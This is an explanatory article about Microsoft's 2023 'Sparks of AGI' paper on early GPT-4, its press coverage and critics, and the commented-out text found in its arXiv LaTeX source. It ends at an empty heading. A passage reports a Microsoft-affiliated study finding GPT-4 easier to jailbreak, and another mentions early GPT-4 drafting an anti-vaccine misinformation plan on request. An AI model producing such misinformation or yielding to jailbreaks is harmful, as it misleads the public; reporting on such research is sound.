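# The New York Times on Sébastien Bubeck's "Sparks of AGI" paper, and the comments left in its LaTeX source

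## The Sparks paper and how its source file became public

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" is a 154-page paper by fourteen Microsoft researchers. They posted it on 22 March 2023 to arXiv, the public archive where scientists share papers, usually before peer review. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI had announced it earlier that month, but the Microsoft team had been working since the previous autumn with early GPT-4, an unreleased, text-only version. They concluded that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, a machine with broad intellectual abilities at or above human level. Within a day or so, readers had downloaded the plain-text file used to typeset the paper and found passages that the researchers had hidden but not deleted, including a different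 draft title. The New York Times covered the paper in May 2023, when Cade Metz interviewed its authors and their critics, and covered the draft title in March 2024.

The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, was a theorist. He was a Senior Principal Research Manager in the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, according to *First Contact* (2023), the University of Washington's notice for a lecture he gave that April. He had joined Microsoft Research in 2014 after three years as an assistant professor at Princeton, and had won prizes for mathematical work on how learning algorithms behave, in convex optimization, online algorithms and adversarial robustness. The lecture's title echoed the paper's hidden draft title. Bubeck later became a vice president at Microsoft and then left for OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's profile, *Sébastien Bubeck*.

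His team got the model because Microsoft was OpenAI's backer and customer. David Kestenbaum, who told the story in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a June 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life, says the model reached Microsoft in September 2022. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and a co-author of the paper, described the first demonstration in a podcast interview published by Microsoft Research (2023). Greg Brockman of OpenAI ran it, and the model was then codenamed Davinci 3, which appears in the source file as DV3. Brockman had it answer multiple-choice questions from a school biology exam and then explain its answers. Lee was struck that the explanations used the word "because" and that the causes and effects lined up. He asked Eric Horvitz, sitting next to him, where the analysis was coming from, and Horvitz said he had no idea.

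A small number of Microsoft staff then got access after signing non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss the model only with one another, so some of them met every Friday in a conference room to compare what they had seen. For months, no outsider could challenge their views of early GPT-4. Kestenbaum reports that all fourteen came to similar conclusions, including Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who had at first thought the model was bluffing. Lee, though, told Kestenbaum he was still unwilling to say that the model truly understands.

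Microsoft also had a large financial stake in the model. Kestenbaum puts its investment in OpenAI at over a billion dollars by the time of the demonstration; Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune article from that January, has "billions" in the headline. Microsoft had built its new Bing search engine on the model, and the host of the company's podcast said that he, Lee and other colleagues had both evaluated GPT-4 and supported its integration into Microsoft products. So some of the people examining the model were also helping to bring it to market, and Microsoft stood to benefit if they found that it was a step towards AGI. That doesn't make their observations wrong, and Lee had gone into the first demonstration a little worried about how much Microsoft was spending on this kind of AI. The Decoder, an AI news site, ended its report on the paper by remarking that the work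 was good publicity for GPT-4 either way.

### What the authors claimed, and how they tested it

The paper's central claim, made in the abstract, is that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, given the breadth and depth of what it could do. The abstract also makes a weaker claim, that GPT-4 and its contemporaries showed more general intelligence than earlier AI models, which The Decoder took to be the real message. The team often compared GPT-4's answers with those of its predecessor, ChatGPT, which can establish the weaker claim, but the stronger one depends on what counts as AGI.

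Here the authors took human-level ability as their mark, and then added a disclaimer, which The Decoder quotes. They did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, or that it came close to doing anything a human can do, or that it had motives and goals of its own, although each of the last two figures in some definitions of AGI. For "intelligence" they borrowed a definition from 1994: a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. (The show notes of a critical podcast episode, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), trace the citation to an editorial of 1997.)

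"Sparks of AGI" reports that early GPT-4 fell short on several items of that list, and devotes a whole section to its inability to plan ahead. Bubeck added two more gaps in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), which his Microsoft Research profile dates to 23 March 2023, the day after the paper appeared. The model remembered nothing from one session to the next, and nobody could easily teach it a new concept without retraining it. For this reason he accepted the host's suggestion to call it "lowercase" AGI, and said that with memory and learning he would consider it AGI in capital letters. He also thought it was a mistake to require a general intelligence to handle every environment, or to perform optimally, since humans do neither.

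So "incomplete" had a fairly definite meaning, and much of the disagreement is about how large a concession it was. If learning from experience is part of intelligence, as in the 1994 definition, then a system that cannot learn this way is missing something central, but Bubeck saw a general intelligence that lacked some parts.

The method was unusual because machine-learning researchers normally compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that these had become nearly useless for GPT-4. Nobody on his team knew what text OpenAI had trained it on, so any published question might have been included. His example was BIG-bench, a Google test suite whose makers had hidden a code in the files to show whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 had learned the code. The benchmarks were also too easy for it. Exams for people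 were flawed as tests of GPT-4 because they assume things that are true of every human candidate, such as being able to remember yesterday.

The team therefore invented tasks and looked at the answers. In one task, Bubeck told This American Life, they asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on top of the nail. Early GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, then the laptop, the bottle and the nail. In another task, Bubeck asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language inside LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use for their papers. The result was crude but recognisable. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn, so they deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave this code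 to a fresh session and asked it to add a horn, it put the horn on the head.

That follow-up is better evidence than the drawing, because a memorised picture would not help much in finding a head that had moved. Memorisation could more easily explain success on other tasks. Lee's favourite was a puzzle about two men, one of whom moves a cat while the other is out of the room. The task is to work out where each man believes the cat is. Early GPT-4 answered correctly, and added that the box and the basket think nothing. But the puzzle is, as Kestenbaum points out, a variant of a well-known psychological test, and such a test would probably appear in the training text.

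Tasks like these had no answer key, so the researchers decided by hand whether a reply was good. Bubeck admitted that there was no settled way to score creative work such as a film review. The team also ran the model through mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. In arithmetic tests, when the model wrote out the intermediate steps of a short sum of products, it was right every time with numbers up to 40 and 90% of the time with numbers up to 200. The researchers recorded failures too, including one in which the model confidently gave the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. Still, the case for "sparks" rested mostly on examples that the researchers had chosen and judged themselves, and critics would object to this.

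### How commented-out text reaches the public

LaTeX is closer to a programming language than to a word processor. The author types a plain-text file, the LaTeX source, in which commands sit among the words, and a program turns that file into the PDF that people read. When the program meets a percent sign, it ignores the rest of the line. Here is an invented example, which comes from no real paper:

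```
We tested the model on forty puzzles.
% Should we say here who lent us the model? Ask Anna.
```

The PDF will contain only the sentence about the puzzles. The question for Anna stays in the source until someone deletes it. Authors often use the percent sign to leave notes for each other or to set aside a paragraph they may want back. LaTeX has other ways to hide text, such as a pair of commands that makes it ignore everything between them, but the percent sign is the most common.

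Many preprint archives let authors upload a PDF and keep the source private, but arXiv requires the source from anyone who wrote in LaTeX. *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) describes the process: an author uploads the source files, and arXiv compiles the PDF from them, makes some basic checks, announces the paper and creates a permanent record. Any reader can then download the source as well as the PDF. arXiv has good reasons for this, including accessibility and being able to rebuild old papers years later.

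An author cannot easily remove a source file from arXiv. When an author posts a corrected version, the earlier one stays on the site with its source. Seven authors whom Pennekamp and colleagues had warned about their files uploaded clean versions without realising that the old ones would remain available. arXiv's submission agreement gives it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to distribute what it receives, and its privacy policy makes submitters responsible for removing anything private.

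The authors uploaded the source of the Sparks paper to arXiv and arXiv published it, so no one had to leak it or break into anything. ArXiv publishes the source for 93% of its papers.

### How ordinary such leftovers are

In October 2025, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues published *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, a study of a random sample of 100,000 arXiv submissions, about 3.6% of the archive. They extracted more than 12 million comments, removed boilerplate and bare formatting commands, and had a language model search the remaining 6.6 million for sensitive material. It flagged 9,926 papers, or 9.9%. Most of the detections were personal details such as names and phone numbers, but over three thousand concerned peer review, a similar number concerned disputes between co-authors, and 47 were login credentials. The total is the model's count, of which the researchers checked by hand every credential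 and about a tenth of the findings on personal details, reviews and disputes.

In April 2026, Pennekamp and colleagues published a study of all 2.7 million submissions to the archive with source files up to the end of 2025. They looked for unused files, metadata (such as where someone took a photograph) and comments. They found comments in 95% of submissions. Many came from journal and conference templates, so the researchers discarded anything that occurred in more than two submissions. After that, 75% still had comments, and 88% had at least one of the three kinds of leftovers.

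The 9.9% and 88% figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things. Dubniczky and colleagues looked for secrets, and a discarded title would not fit any of their five named categories, so the broader count is the more useful comparison for the Sparks paper. Pennekamp and colleagues had a language model sort the comments by type. It classed 44% as academic prose (dropped paragraphs, other wordings and earlier versions of an argument) and another 7.9% as conversation between authors. The researchers also read some comments by hand and found notes admitting weaknesses that the published paper left out, though they did not try to count these. Computer science papers held more leftovers than papers in other fields. Of the 112 authors who answered the survey, all of whom had just been warned about their own files, only 41% said they had known that the source was available and what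 this implied.

We can infer almost nothing about the Sparks authors from the presence of commented-out text in the paper's source, since three in four papers have some. Sparks stood out because of its subject, and perhaps simply because people looked. In May 2025, Pennekamp and colleagues put web links in the hidden parts of one of their own papers to see whether anyone would follow them, and had recorded no visits by the time they wrote about it.

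Dubniczky and colleagues found that 4.6% of the papers in their sample had LaTeX files without a single comment, which suggests that someone had cleaned them. Large companies, including Microsoft, were over-represented among these papers. Some Microsoft researchers evidently cleaned their files, but this doesn't show that most Microsoft papers are clean, or that the company had a rule which Bubeck's team ignored.

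The best-known tool for cleaning LaTeX source is Google's arxiv-latex-cleaner. It strips out comments, deletes files the paper does not use, and can remove particular commands that the user names. arXiv has recommended it since 2019 but does not require it. The tool works by matching patterns of characters, so it misses some of the rarer ways of hiding text and occasionally deletes something the paper needs. Few authors seem to clean their source thoroughly with any tool. Pennekamp and colleagues found plain percent-sign comments in 94% of the papers they could compile.

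Dubniczky and colleagues do not mention the Sparks paper. Pennekamp and colleagues call it "the GPT-4 paper" and cite it as the case that brought the problem to wider notice. They write that it "purposefully omitted" details about toxicity and intellectual property, which is more than their evidence supports. They cite only a reader's "uncommented version" of the paper, and a percent sign in the LaTeX source shows that somebody took a passage out but doesn't show why.

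Their technical finding is better supported. They ran arxiv-latex-cleaner on the Sparks source, which contained 206 unused files, 77% of the total. The tool removed the comments that had caused the stir. It also deleted a file the paper needed to compile and altered some of the visible text, so Bubeck and his co-authors would have had to repair the result by hand before posting it.

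## What the authors and their critics told The New York Times in May 2023

The New York Times published Cade Metz's *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the Sparks paper appeared. The Khaleej Times in the United Arab Emirates reprinted it. Metz quotes three of the paper's authors (Bubeck, Peter Lee and Ece Kamar) and two critics, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University and Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley. He does not mention the draft title, which readers had found in March. He asks whether the industry is building something like human intelligence or some of its brightest people are letting their imaginations run away with them.

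Metz defines AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, the definition the authors had set aside in their disclaimer. The headline also uses the phrase "human reasoning", although the authors had written that GPT-4's patterns of intelligence were "decidedly not human-like", in a passage The Decoder quotes. But Metz understates their claim when he writes that they saw the system as a step toward AGI. They had said in the abstract that it could reasonably be seen as an early version of an AGI system.

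### The examples Metz chose

Metz opens with the stacking puzzle, which he presents as a question that should require an intuitive grasp of the physical world. He quotes the part of early GPT-4's answer that placed the laptop on the eggs, screen down and keyboard up, so that its flat, rigid surface could support the next layer. He leaves out ChatGPT's attempt to rest the eggs on a nail, so readers cannot tell how much better GPT-4's answer was than ChatGPT's. That improvement was half of Bubeck's point when he told the story on the radio. Metz also does not report anyone trying the stack with real eggs.

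One of the first things the team asked for was a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof, Euclid's, shows that if you multiply together any finite list of primes and add one, the result has a prime factor that is not on the list. Bubeck found the poem so good, both as mathematics and as verse, that he had trouble understanding what he was chatting with. Metz takes one of his remarks about it from a March seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not from an interview. The poem is fair evidence that the model could combine two skills, but much weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning, because Euclid's proof is in many textbooks and web pages and probably appeared many times in the training text.

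Bubeck took the unicorn as a sign that GPT-4 had a concept of what a unicorn is. He told Microsoft Research that earlier image-recognition networks could label a cat without really having the idea of a cat, so a tiny change to the picture could fool them. GPT-4, by contrast, had assembled a head, a horn and legs. Metz describes the test with the missing horn but leaves out that the team had also turned the animal round and started a fresh session, so his version makes memorisation look more likely than it was. Bubeck was also "pretty sure" that there were no TikZ unicorns online to memorise, since nobody would draw one in a mathematical language. That is plausible, but he could not search the training text to check.

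The other examples in the article are a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from age, sex, weight, height and blood tests, a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. Metz writes that the system seemed to understand many different fields and to combine what it knew of them. Presumably nobody had written the electron letter before, so copying can't explain it. But such a request has no right answer, and newspaper readers had to trust that the letter was good. Someone could have tested the diabetes program on real patients' records, but Metz mentions no such test.

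### What Bubeck, Lee and Kamar said

Lee told Metz that his initial scepticism had turned into frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear", because he could not see where the answers were coming from. People were amazed at the text GPT-4 could generate, but he thought it was far better at analysing and judging text than at writing it. Bubeck said the model had managed many, if not most, of the things he had expected it to fail at.

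Kamar was more guarded. "These behaviors are not always consistent," she said, and Metz adds that such systems can at times seem terribly dense. Bubeck had described this more fully in his March interview with Microsoft Research. His favourite demonstration began with a sum, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27. He asked GPT-4 to change one digit so that the total would change in a particular way. A person would try the digits one by one. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, and when the choice was wrong, it made further mistakes in justifying it. Bubeck called these very serious limitations, particularly for mathematics. Metz's article includes none of Bubeck's account, and Kamar's sentence is its only concession from any of the authors.

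Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they had not known what to call the behaviour they were seeing, and had chosen the title "Sparks of AGI" hoping to capture other researchers' imagination. By their own account, they chose it at least partly for its effect, though on scientists rather than customers. Metz does not report what else they had considered, or whether the other authors agreed.

### Physical experience, and the comparison with people

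Some researchers, whom Metz does not name, argue that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world, which GPT-4 in theory lacks. In the stacking puzzle, the model made a sensible plan for objects it had never handled. This partly counters their argument, but a single puzzle cannot show how far the ability extends.

Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he saw no problem with a generally intelligent being that lived only in the digital world. But he thought that a system trained like GPT-4 would reach a fundamental limit when asked to discover new facts, because it could not run experiments, as babies do when they play with a ball. He suggested connecting such a system to a simulator during training. He agreed with the critics that experience matters, but he tied it to discovery and did not make it part of the definition of intelligence.

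Gopnik, a professor of psychology who belongs to Berkeley's AI research group, had no doubt that systems like GPT-4 were powerful, but she was not convinced that anything like human reasoning or common sense produced their text. She said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, including the people who work on them, and that a constant comparison between AI and humans, as if they were contestants in a game show, is "just not the right way to think about it". "Sparks of AGI" used human-level ability as its benchmark, and if Gopnik is right, that comparison would have been a mistake even with far more careful tests.

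They had already conceded part of this. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that anthropomorphism was a big danger and that GPT-4's intelligence was clearly not human-like. But in the same interview, he said he could not really distinguish its theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people know and believe) from an adult's. He gave the example of an argument with his wife. He had not understood what she wanted, so he described the situation to GPT-4, and he said he learned something from its advice. That may well be true, but one would also expect good advice about a quarrel from a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about quarrels.

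### Why outsiders could not check the results

According to Metz, outside experts could not verify the paper's claims because the team had tested early GPT-4, which had not yet had the extra training meant to stop it producing things like hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, which could explain any failure to reproduce the results. Even if public GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly, a sceptic could reply that OpenAI had since trained it on the published questions. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises the AI industry, raised that possibility in his newsletter in March 2023, after hearing from a colleague, Ernie Davis, that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data.

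Marcus mainly complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the model had been trained on. Access to early GPT-4 would not have solved this. A tester needs to know what was in the training text to tell whether a model has worked out an answer or recalled it. Without that information, Marcus wrote, scientists "literally" could not test the paper's core claim with serious scrutiny. He overstates this a little. A tester can devise questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have recalled, as the team did with the reversed unicorn, and can compare two models without knowing how either was trained. But he is right about many of the paper's other examples, including Lee's puzzle about the cat.

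Later models are far more capable, but that does not settle whether the 2023 tests were sound. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that an AI would give an unambiguous demonstration if it proved theorems that people could not. He thought this plausible and gave the hypothetical example of GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI agents now write papers on open scientific problems. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an automated judge agreed with scientists on all 41 verdicts about whether a paper had done what they asked, but only 69% of the time about its scientific quality and impact. However, these systems differ from early GPT-4 and were trained differently, and a forecast can come true even if the evidence for it was poor. Whether early GPT-4 reasoned about the cat or recalled a familiar story depends on what OpenAI had trained it on by 2022.

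The argument about the word AGI continues. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in Nature by four researchers who hold that generally intelligent systems already exist. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence.

### The charge that the paper was public relations

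According to Metz, some AI experts thought the paper was opportunistic because it made large claims about a technology that nobody fully understood. Sap went further and said that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", citing the Sparks paper as an example. He is the only named critic in the article who makes this charge. Gopnik does not discuss the authors' motives.

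Sap pointed to the paper's introduction, where, he said, the authors admit to a "subjective and informal" approach that might not meet strict scientific standards. That admission bears on the strength of their evidence, because researchers who choose and grade their own examples can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often it will. It is little evidence of why they wrote the paper. A publicist would not normally volunteer that the evidence might fall short, and scientists reporting an informal exploration should say so. It is fair to object that a caveat in the introduction does little to limit publicity when everyone will repeat the title, but that is a criticism of the title, and the admission doesn't support it.

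Other facts in the article are more directly relevant to the charge. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Bubeck and Lee had picked a title to capture people's imagination. Microsoft had also reorganised parts of its research labs to include groups dedicated to the idea, and Bubeck was to run one of them.

Microsoft clearly stood to gain from the paper, but nothing Sap told Metz shows that the company or the authors meant it as advertising. Metz himself remarks that claims about AGI can be "a reputation killer" for computer scientists, so the authors were taking a risk. A Microsoft spokesperson also told Motherboard that the company was "not focused on trying to achieve AGI" and wanted to help people with their work rather than replace them, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023). That would be an odd thing to say if Microsoft had planned the paper as a pitch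 for AGI.

Sap had a better argument, which Metz does not mention. That same month, he co-authored *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy et al., 2023), a study of theory of mind that tested 15 language models on six tasks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. One task used stories like Lee's, in which somebody moves an object while another character is away. Public GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the ordinary versions correctly. The researchers then changed the stories so that the returning character could see where the object was, either by making the container transparent or by putting the object on it instead of in it. GPT-4 got none of these right, while an older OpenAI model got about 70% of them.

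This suggests that GPT-4 had learned the pattern of a well-known test and followed it even when the story no longer fitted. Shapira and colleagues concluded that Bubeck's team had over-generalised about theory of mind from ten examples. Their own study was limited because it tested the public model, which Microsoft called weaker, and used multiple-choice questions. They acknowledged that GPT-4 might do better if it reasoned step by step. They also held that a model which fails even one such task does not have theory of mind in general. Bubeck would be unlikely to accept so strict a standard, since he thought a general intelligence need not cope with every environment. Still, a few well-chosen successes would never reveal this weakness, and anyone who had varied the cat puzzle in this way might have found it.

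McCoy and colleagues later found a similar weakness in an experiment that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions alongside the phrase "sparks of artificial general intelligence". GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when the answer was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding works the same way in both cases. A researcher who tried only natural-sounding sentences would have greatly overestimated the model.

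Bubeck's team defended their informal approach by saying that GPT-4 might have seen any published benchmark, a concern that at least one of the model's severest critics shared. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) also avoids standard sets of questions, partly because nobody could know which questions were in the model's training data. But it also points out that a model may have been trained on an equivalent problem in different words, so a question that is new to the tester may not be new to the model. Bubeck's team had good reason to invent their own tasks, but they could also have invented many versions of each and counted the failures, as they did for arithmetic.

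Marcus had made much the same charge as Sap two months earlier, calling the paper a press release "masquerading as science", but he objected to the secrecy about the model, not to the authors' caveats. He argued that companies may keep secrets, as Coca-Cola does with its formula, but should not then expect scientific credit for something nobody else can examine. He also thought the phrase "early (yet still incomplete) version" was too vague to be wrong, and asked whether a calculator would qualify. A calculator would not, because the authors based their claim on the breadth of what GPT-4 could do. However, they gave no threshold, so critics cannot show that the model fell short.

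Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a milder criticism that doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives. Ringer said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", and worried that people would trust a deeply flawed system if they heard that it was highly intelligent. Several researchers similarly told This American Life that proving intelligence would take all kinds of experiments that nobody had yet done. Ringer later co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that talk of AGI makes bad science worse and creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are aiming for.

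Two days after Metz's article, Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* said the Sparks paper had "resurfaced" in a provocative New York Times story. Axios repeated the egg puzzle and the claim that GPT-4 was a significant step towards AGI, and said that experts disagreed about whether this kind of AI would level off. It left out Sap's public-relations charge and the problem of checking the results. It printed the authors' definition of AGI, which includes planning and the ability to learn from experience, but not their finding that GPT-4 was poor at planning.

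## What the commented-out text in the source file shows

### Who found what

On 23 March 2023, the day after the Sparks paper appeared, an anonymous Twitter account called DV posted a thread about the paper's LaTeX source. DV wrote about the model's codename, the cost of training it, a description of it as text-only, and two removed sections on toxic content. Another account, Near (@nearcyan), pointed out the draft title, "First Contact With an AGI System", which the archived text of DV's thread does not mention. A discussion followed on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

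Anyone could check the quotations by downloading the source, but it is harder to tell what they mean, because a LaTeX file doesn't record who typed a passage, when, or who later hid it. Pennekamp and colleagues found that some submissions accidentally included a complete Git history, a log of who changed which line and when. Such a log for the Sparks paper would make most of the questions below easy to settle.

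### The draft title

"First contact" is the science-fiction phrase for the first meeting between humans and aliens. This American Life also used it as the title of its segment on the Microsoft team, in an episode about people trying to understand non-humans. The draft title therefore claims that GPT-4 is an AGI system and that using it is something like meeting another being. The second claim is open to Alison Gopnik's objection to anthropomorphism.

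The commented-out title is some evidence that the authors privately believed something stronger than they published, since at least one of them liked it enough to type it into the paper. But the file doesn't show whether the other thirteen liked it, or whether it was ever more than a placeholder. People often give a draft a bolder title than they would defend in public.

The published paper is also closer to the draft than it looks. It drops the unqualified claim from the title but keeps a hedged version in the abstract, which is roughly what a sceptical colleague would have asked for.

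Bubeck also didn't treat the phrase as a secret. He reused "First Contact" for his University of Washington lecture that April. He may have been making light of the discovery, but he probably wouldn't have reused the phrase if it had badly embarrassed him.

### The third author

A hidden version of the author list had DV3 in third place. DV rightly took this to be the internal name for GPT-4, short for Davinci 3. (The codename has no evident connection with the account's name.)

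DV3's position, third among fifteen names, doesn't indicate how much the model contributed, because the published list is in alphabetical order. That list begins Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan, so a name starting with D would come third.

The listing was probably a joke, though one of the authors may have half meant it, since the paper reproduces a great deal of GPT-4's output. Either way, they had good reason to remove it, because arXiv had announced in January 2023 that authors should not list AI language tools as authors.

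### The cost of training

According to other comments in the source, the cost of training GPT-4 was unknown. DV concluded that the researchers did not know it. This seems correct, though a comment in a draft shows only what one author knew when writing it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published on 14 March, cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it or the data. VentureBeat quotes that passage, along with a complaint from Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI that OpenAI was proudly disclosing nothing about its training set. The hidden remarks suggest that the Microsoft team knew little more than outsiders did, even after months of access under non-disclosure agreements.

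This minor find bears on a claim in the published abstract, where "Sparks of AGI" says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with "an unprecedented scale of compute and data". Bubeck's team could have known that the scale was unprecedented without knowing the figures, for example because OpenAI told them so. But the paper gives no figure, and the remarks suggest that the team had none to give. Readers, and perhaps the team too, had to take the claim on trust. The find also strengthens Gary Marcus's complaint that nobody outside OpenAI knew what had gone into the model. If OpenAI would not tell its closest partners the cost, it is less surprising that Bubeck's team did not know the training text either.

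### "Text-only"

The source also described the model as text-only. DV saw a contradiction, because OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 could take images as well as text.

The description and the announcement that DV compared did not contradict each other, because they were about different versions of the model. Bubeck's team had tested an earlier version, which handled only text. Ece Kamar told This American Life that when Bubeck texted her that the model could create images, she objected that it was "just text in text out". The unicorn surprised her because the model handled only text.

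A better question, close to the one DV asked, is whether OpenAI used any pictures in training this version. "Text-only" describes what a user could type in and get back, so it does not by itself settle this. David Kestenbaum says on the programme that the model had never seen anything, which may well be true, but he also says that the details of its training were not public. If the training had included pictures of animals, the unicorn would be weaker evidence that a model can learn the layout of a body from words alone. Neither the published paper nor the commented-out remark can rule this out, because the people who wrote them did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on.

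### The removed sections on toxic content

DV's most serious finds were two sections on toxic content that the authors had written and then left out. In one, they wrote that the model produced such content "without any prompting".

The phrase could mean that the model wrote something hateful when the user had typed nothing hateful, or when it was given no text at all. Either would be more troubling than a model that writes abuse on request, because an ordinary user might run into it without looking for it. But we can't tell from the phrase how often this happened. It also describes early GPT-4, not the tuned model that OpenAI released.

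DV worried about public safety and thought people ought to know what had been taken out. This concern depends on somebody having removed the sections to keep the public from reading them. The source shows only that one or more authors wrote the sections and that the published paper left them out. The file would look the same if someone had thought the measurements unfinished or the 154-page paper long enough without them, if the results had seemed out of date once OpenAI had tuned the model, or if a manager or lawyer at Microsoft or OpenAI had asked for the cut.

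We can't be sure that anyone deliberately hid the text. Authors often keep each section of a long paper in its own file, which a main file loads. If they delete the line that loads a section, it disappears from the PDF, but its file stays in the folder and goes to arXiv with the rest. Pennekamp and colleagues describe the material that caused the discussion as a mixture of comments and unused files, so some of it may have become public this way.

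There are reasons to doubt that the authors were hiding the model's capacity for harm. OpenAI had already disclosed it. In a note on the company's technical report dated 14 March, eight days before the Sparks paper, Willison (2023) highlighted the appendices, which gave examples of harmful outputs before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them. "Sparks of AGI" also includes some alarming examples. In a section on the effects on society, the model is asked to create a misinformation campaign and drafts a plan to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children. If the authors had wanted readers to think early GPT-4 was harmless, they would have cut that as well.

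This only partly answers DV. The model wrote the vaccination plan in response to a request, and most of OpenAI's examples were answers to requests for harmful material. The removed passage said that the model also produced toxic content unasked, which a reader could not have learned from the vaccination example.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to be careful. That February, its new Bing chatbot had told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, which Ira Glass recalls at the start of the This American Life segment. A month later, Microsoft would not have welcomed a paper from its own laboratory reporting that an early version of the same model wrote toxic text without prompting.

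By October 2023, however, researchers affiliated with Microsoft had published a study of this subject, covering the trustworthiness and toxicity of several language models. Slashdot's *Microsoft-affiliated Research Finds Flaws in GPT-4* excerpts a report on the study from TechCrunch, a technology news site. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but it did worse when the researchers gave it "jailbreaking" prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety measures. They suggested that this was because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. The improvement that had impressed Bubeck's team may therefore also have made the model easier to misuse.

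The study shows that Microsoft did not forbid all research that reflected badly on GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about the Sparks paper, which came out months earlier, when Bing's chatbot was new. The researchers also said they had worked with Microsoft's product groups to confirm that the weaknesses did not affect services customers were then using, and had shared the work with OpenAI. These sensible precautions also show that people responsible for products could be involved before such research reached the public. If something similar happened in March, it could have led to a cut, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

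None of the passages described above includes a reason for the cut. A note that did would be better evidence of concealment. Apruzzese and Fass (2026) studied the source files of about 600,000 arXiv submissions and found hidden suggestions to avoid mentioning a paper's limitations. A similar comment beside the toxicity sections would strongly support DV's case.

Pennekamp and colleagues mention that the source also had comments on intellectual property, presumably about whether the model's output might infringe somebody's rights, but they do not quote the comments. Microsoft was selling products built on the model, so its lawyers might well have had views on this, but that is a guess and is not based on the file.

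### Reactions, and what became of the file

A Hacker News commenter called DV's thread clickbait. That is about right for DV's points about "text-only", an accurate description that DV misread, and the third author, an amusing but minor detail. It is unfair to the point about the toxicity sections, because DV had found real text on a matter of public interest. DV's only mistake there was to treat the motive for removing the text as obvious.

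Other readers concluded that authors should clean their source before uploading it. One wrote with some glee, in a post from the same year that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, that this is what happens to people who don't run arxiv-latex-cleaner first. The advice is sound for authors who want to protect their privacy. But following it would have made things worse for anyone who shared DV's worry, because a clean file would have left no trace of the toxicity sections.

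Bubeck and his co-authors do not appear to have replied publicly to DV or Near at the time, and no explanation from them for cutting the toxicity sections has come to light. It is also unclear whether they removed the comments from the source when they posted revised versions of the paper. Pennekamp and colleagues found the comments on toxicity and intellectual property when they examined the source for their 2026 study, but they do not say which version they used.

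Whether the comments were ever removed depends partly on how arXiv stores old files, and the two studies disagree about that. Apruzzese and Fass write that a new upload overwrites the earlier source, so nobody can retrieve it. If so, the comments must still have been in the latest version, and the authors never removed them. Pennekamp and colleagues say that the source of every old version stays available, in which case the comments may survive only in the first one.

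Pennekamp and colleagues are probably right, because they downloaded the old files, collecting 4.3 million versions of 2.7 million papers. Apruzzese and Fass worked from arXiv's bulk copy on Amazon's servers, which has only one version of each paper, and this may be why they thought the other versions were gone. So the comments' survival isn't evidence that Bubeck's team left them in on purpose, or even that they neglected to clean up afterwards.

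They could have asked arXiv to remove the old source. Pennekamp and colleagues report that arXiv allows this, although it does not document the option. By then, removing it would have done little good because DV's thread was already in a web archive and other sites keep their own copies of arXiv's files.

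## What The New York Times reported in March 2024 about the draft title

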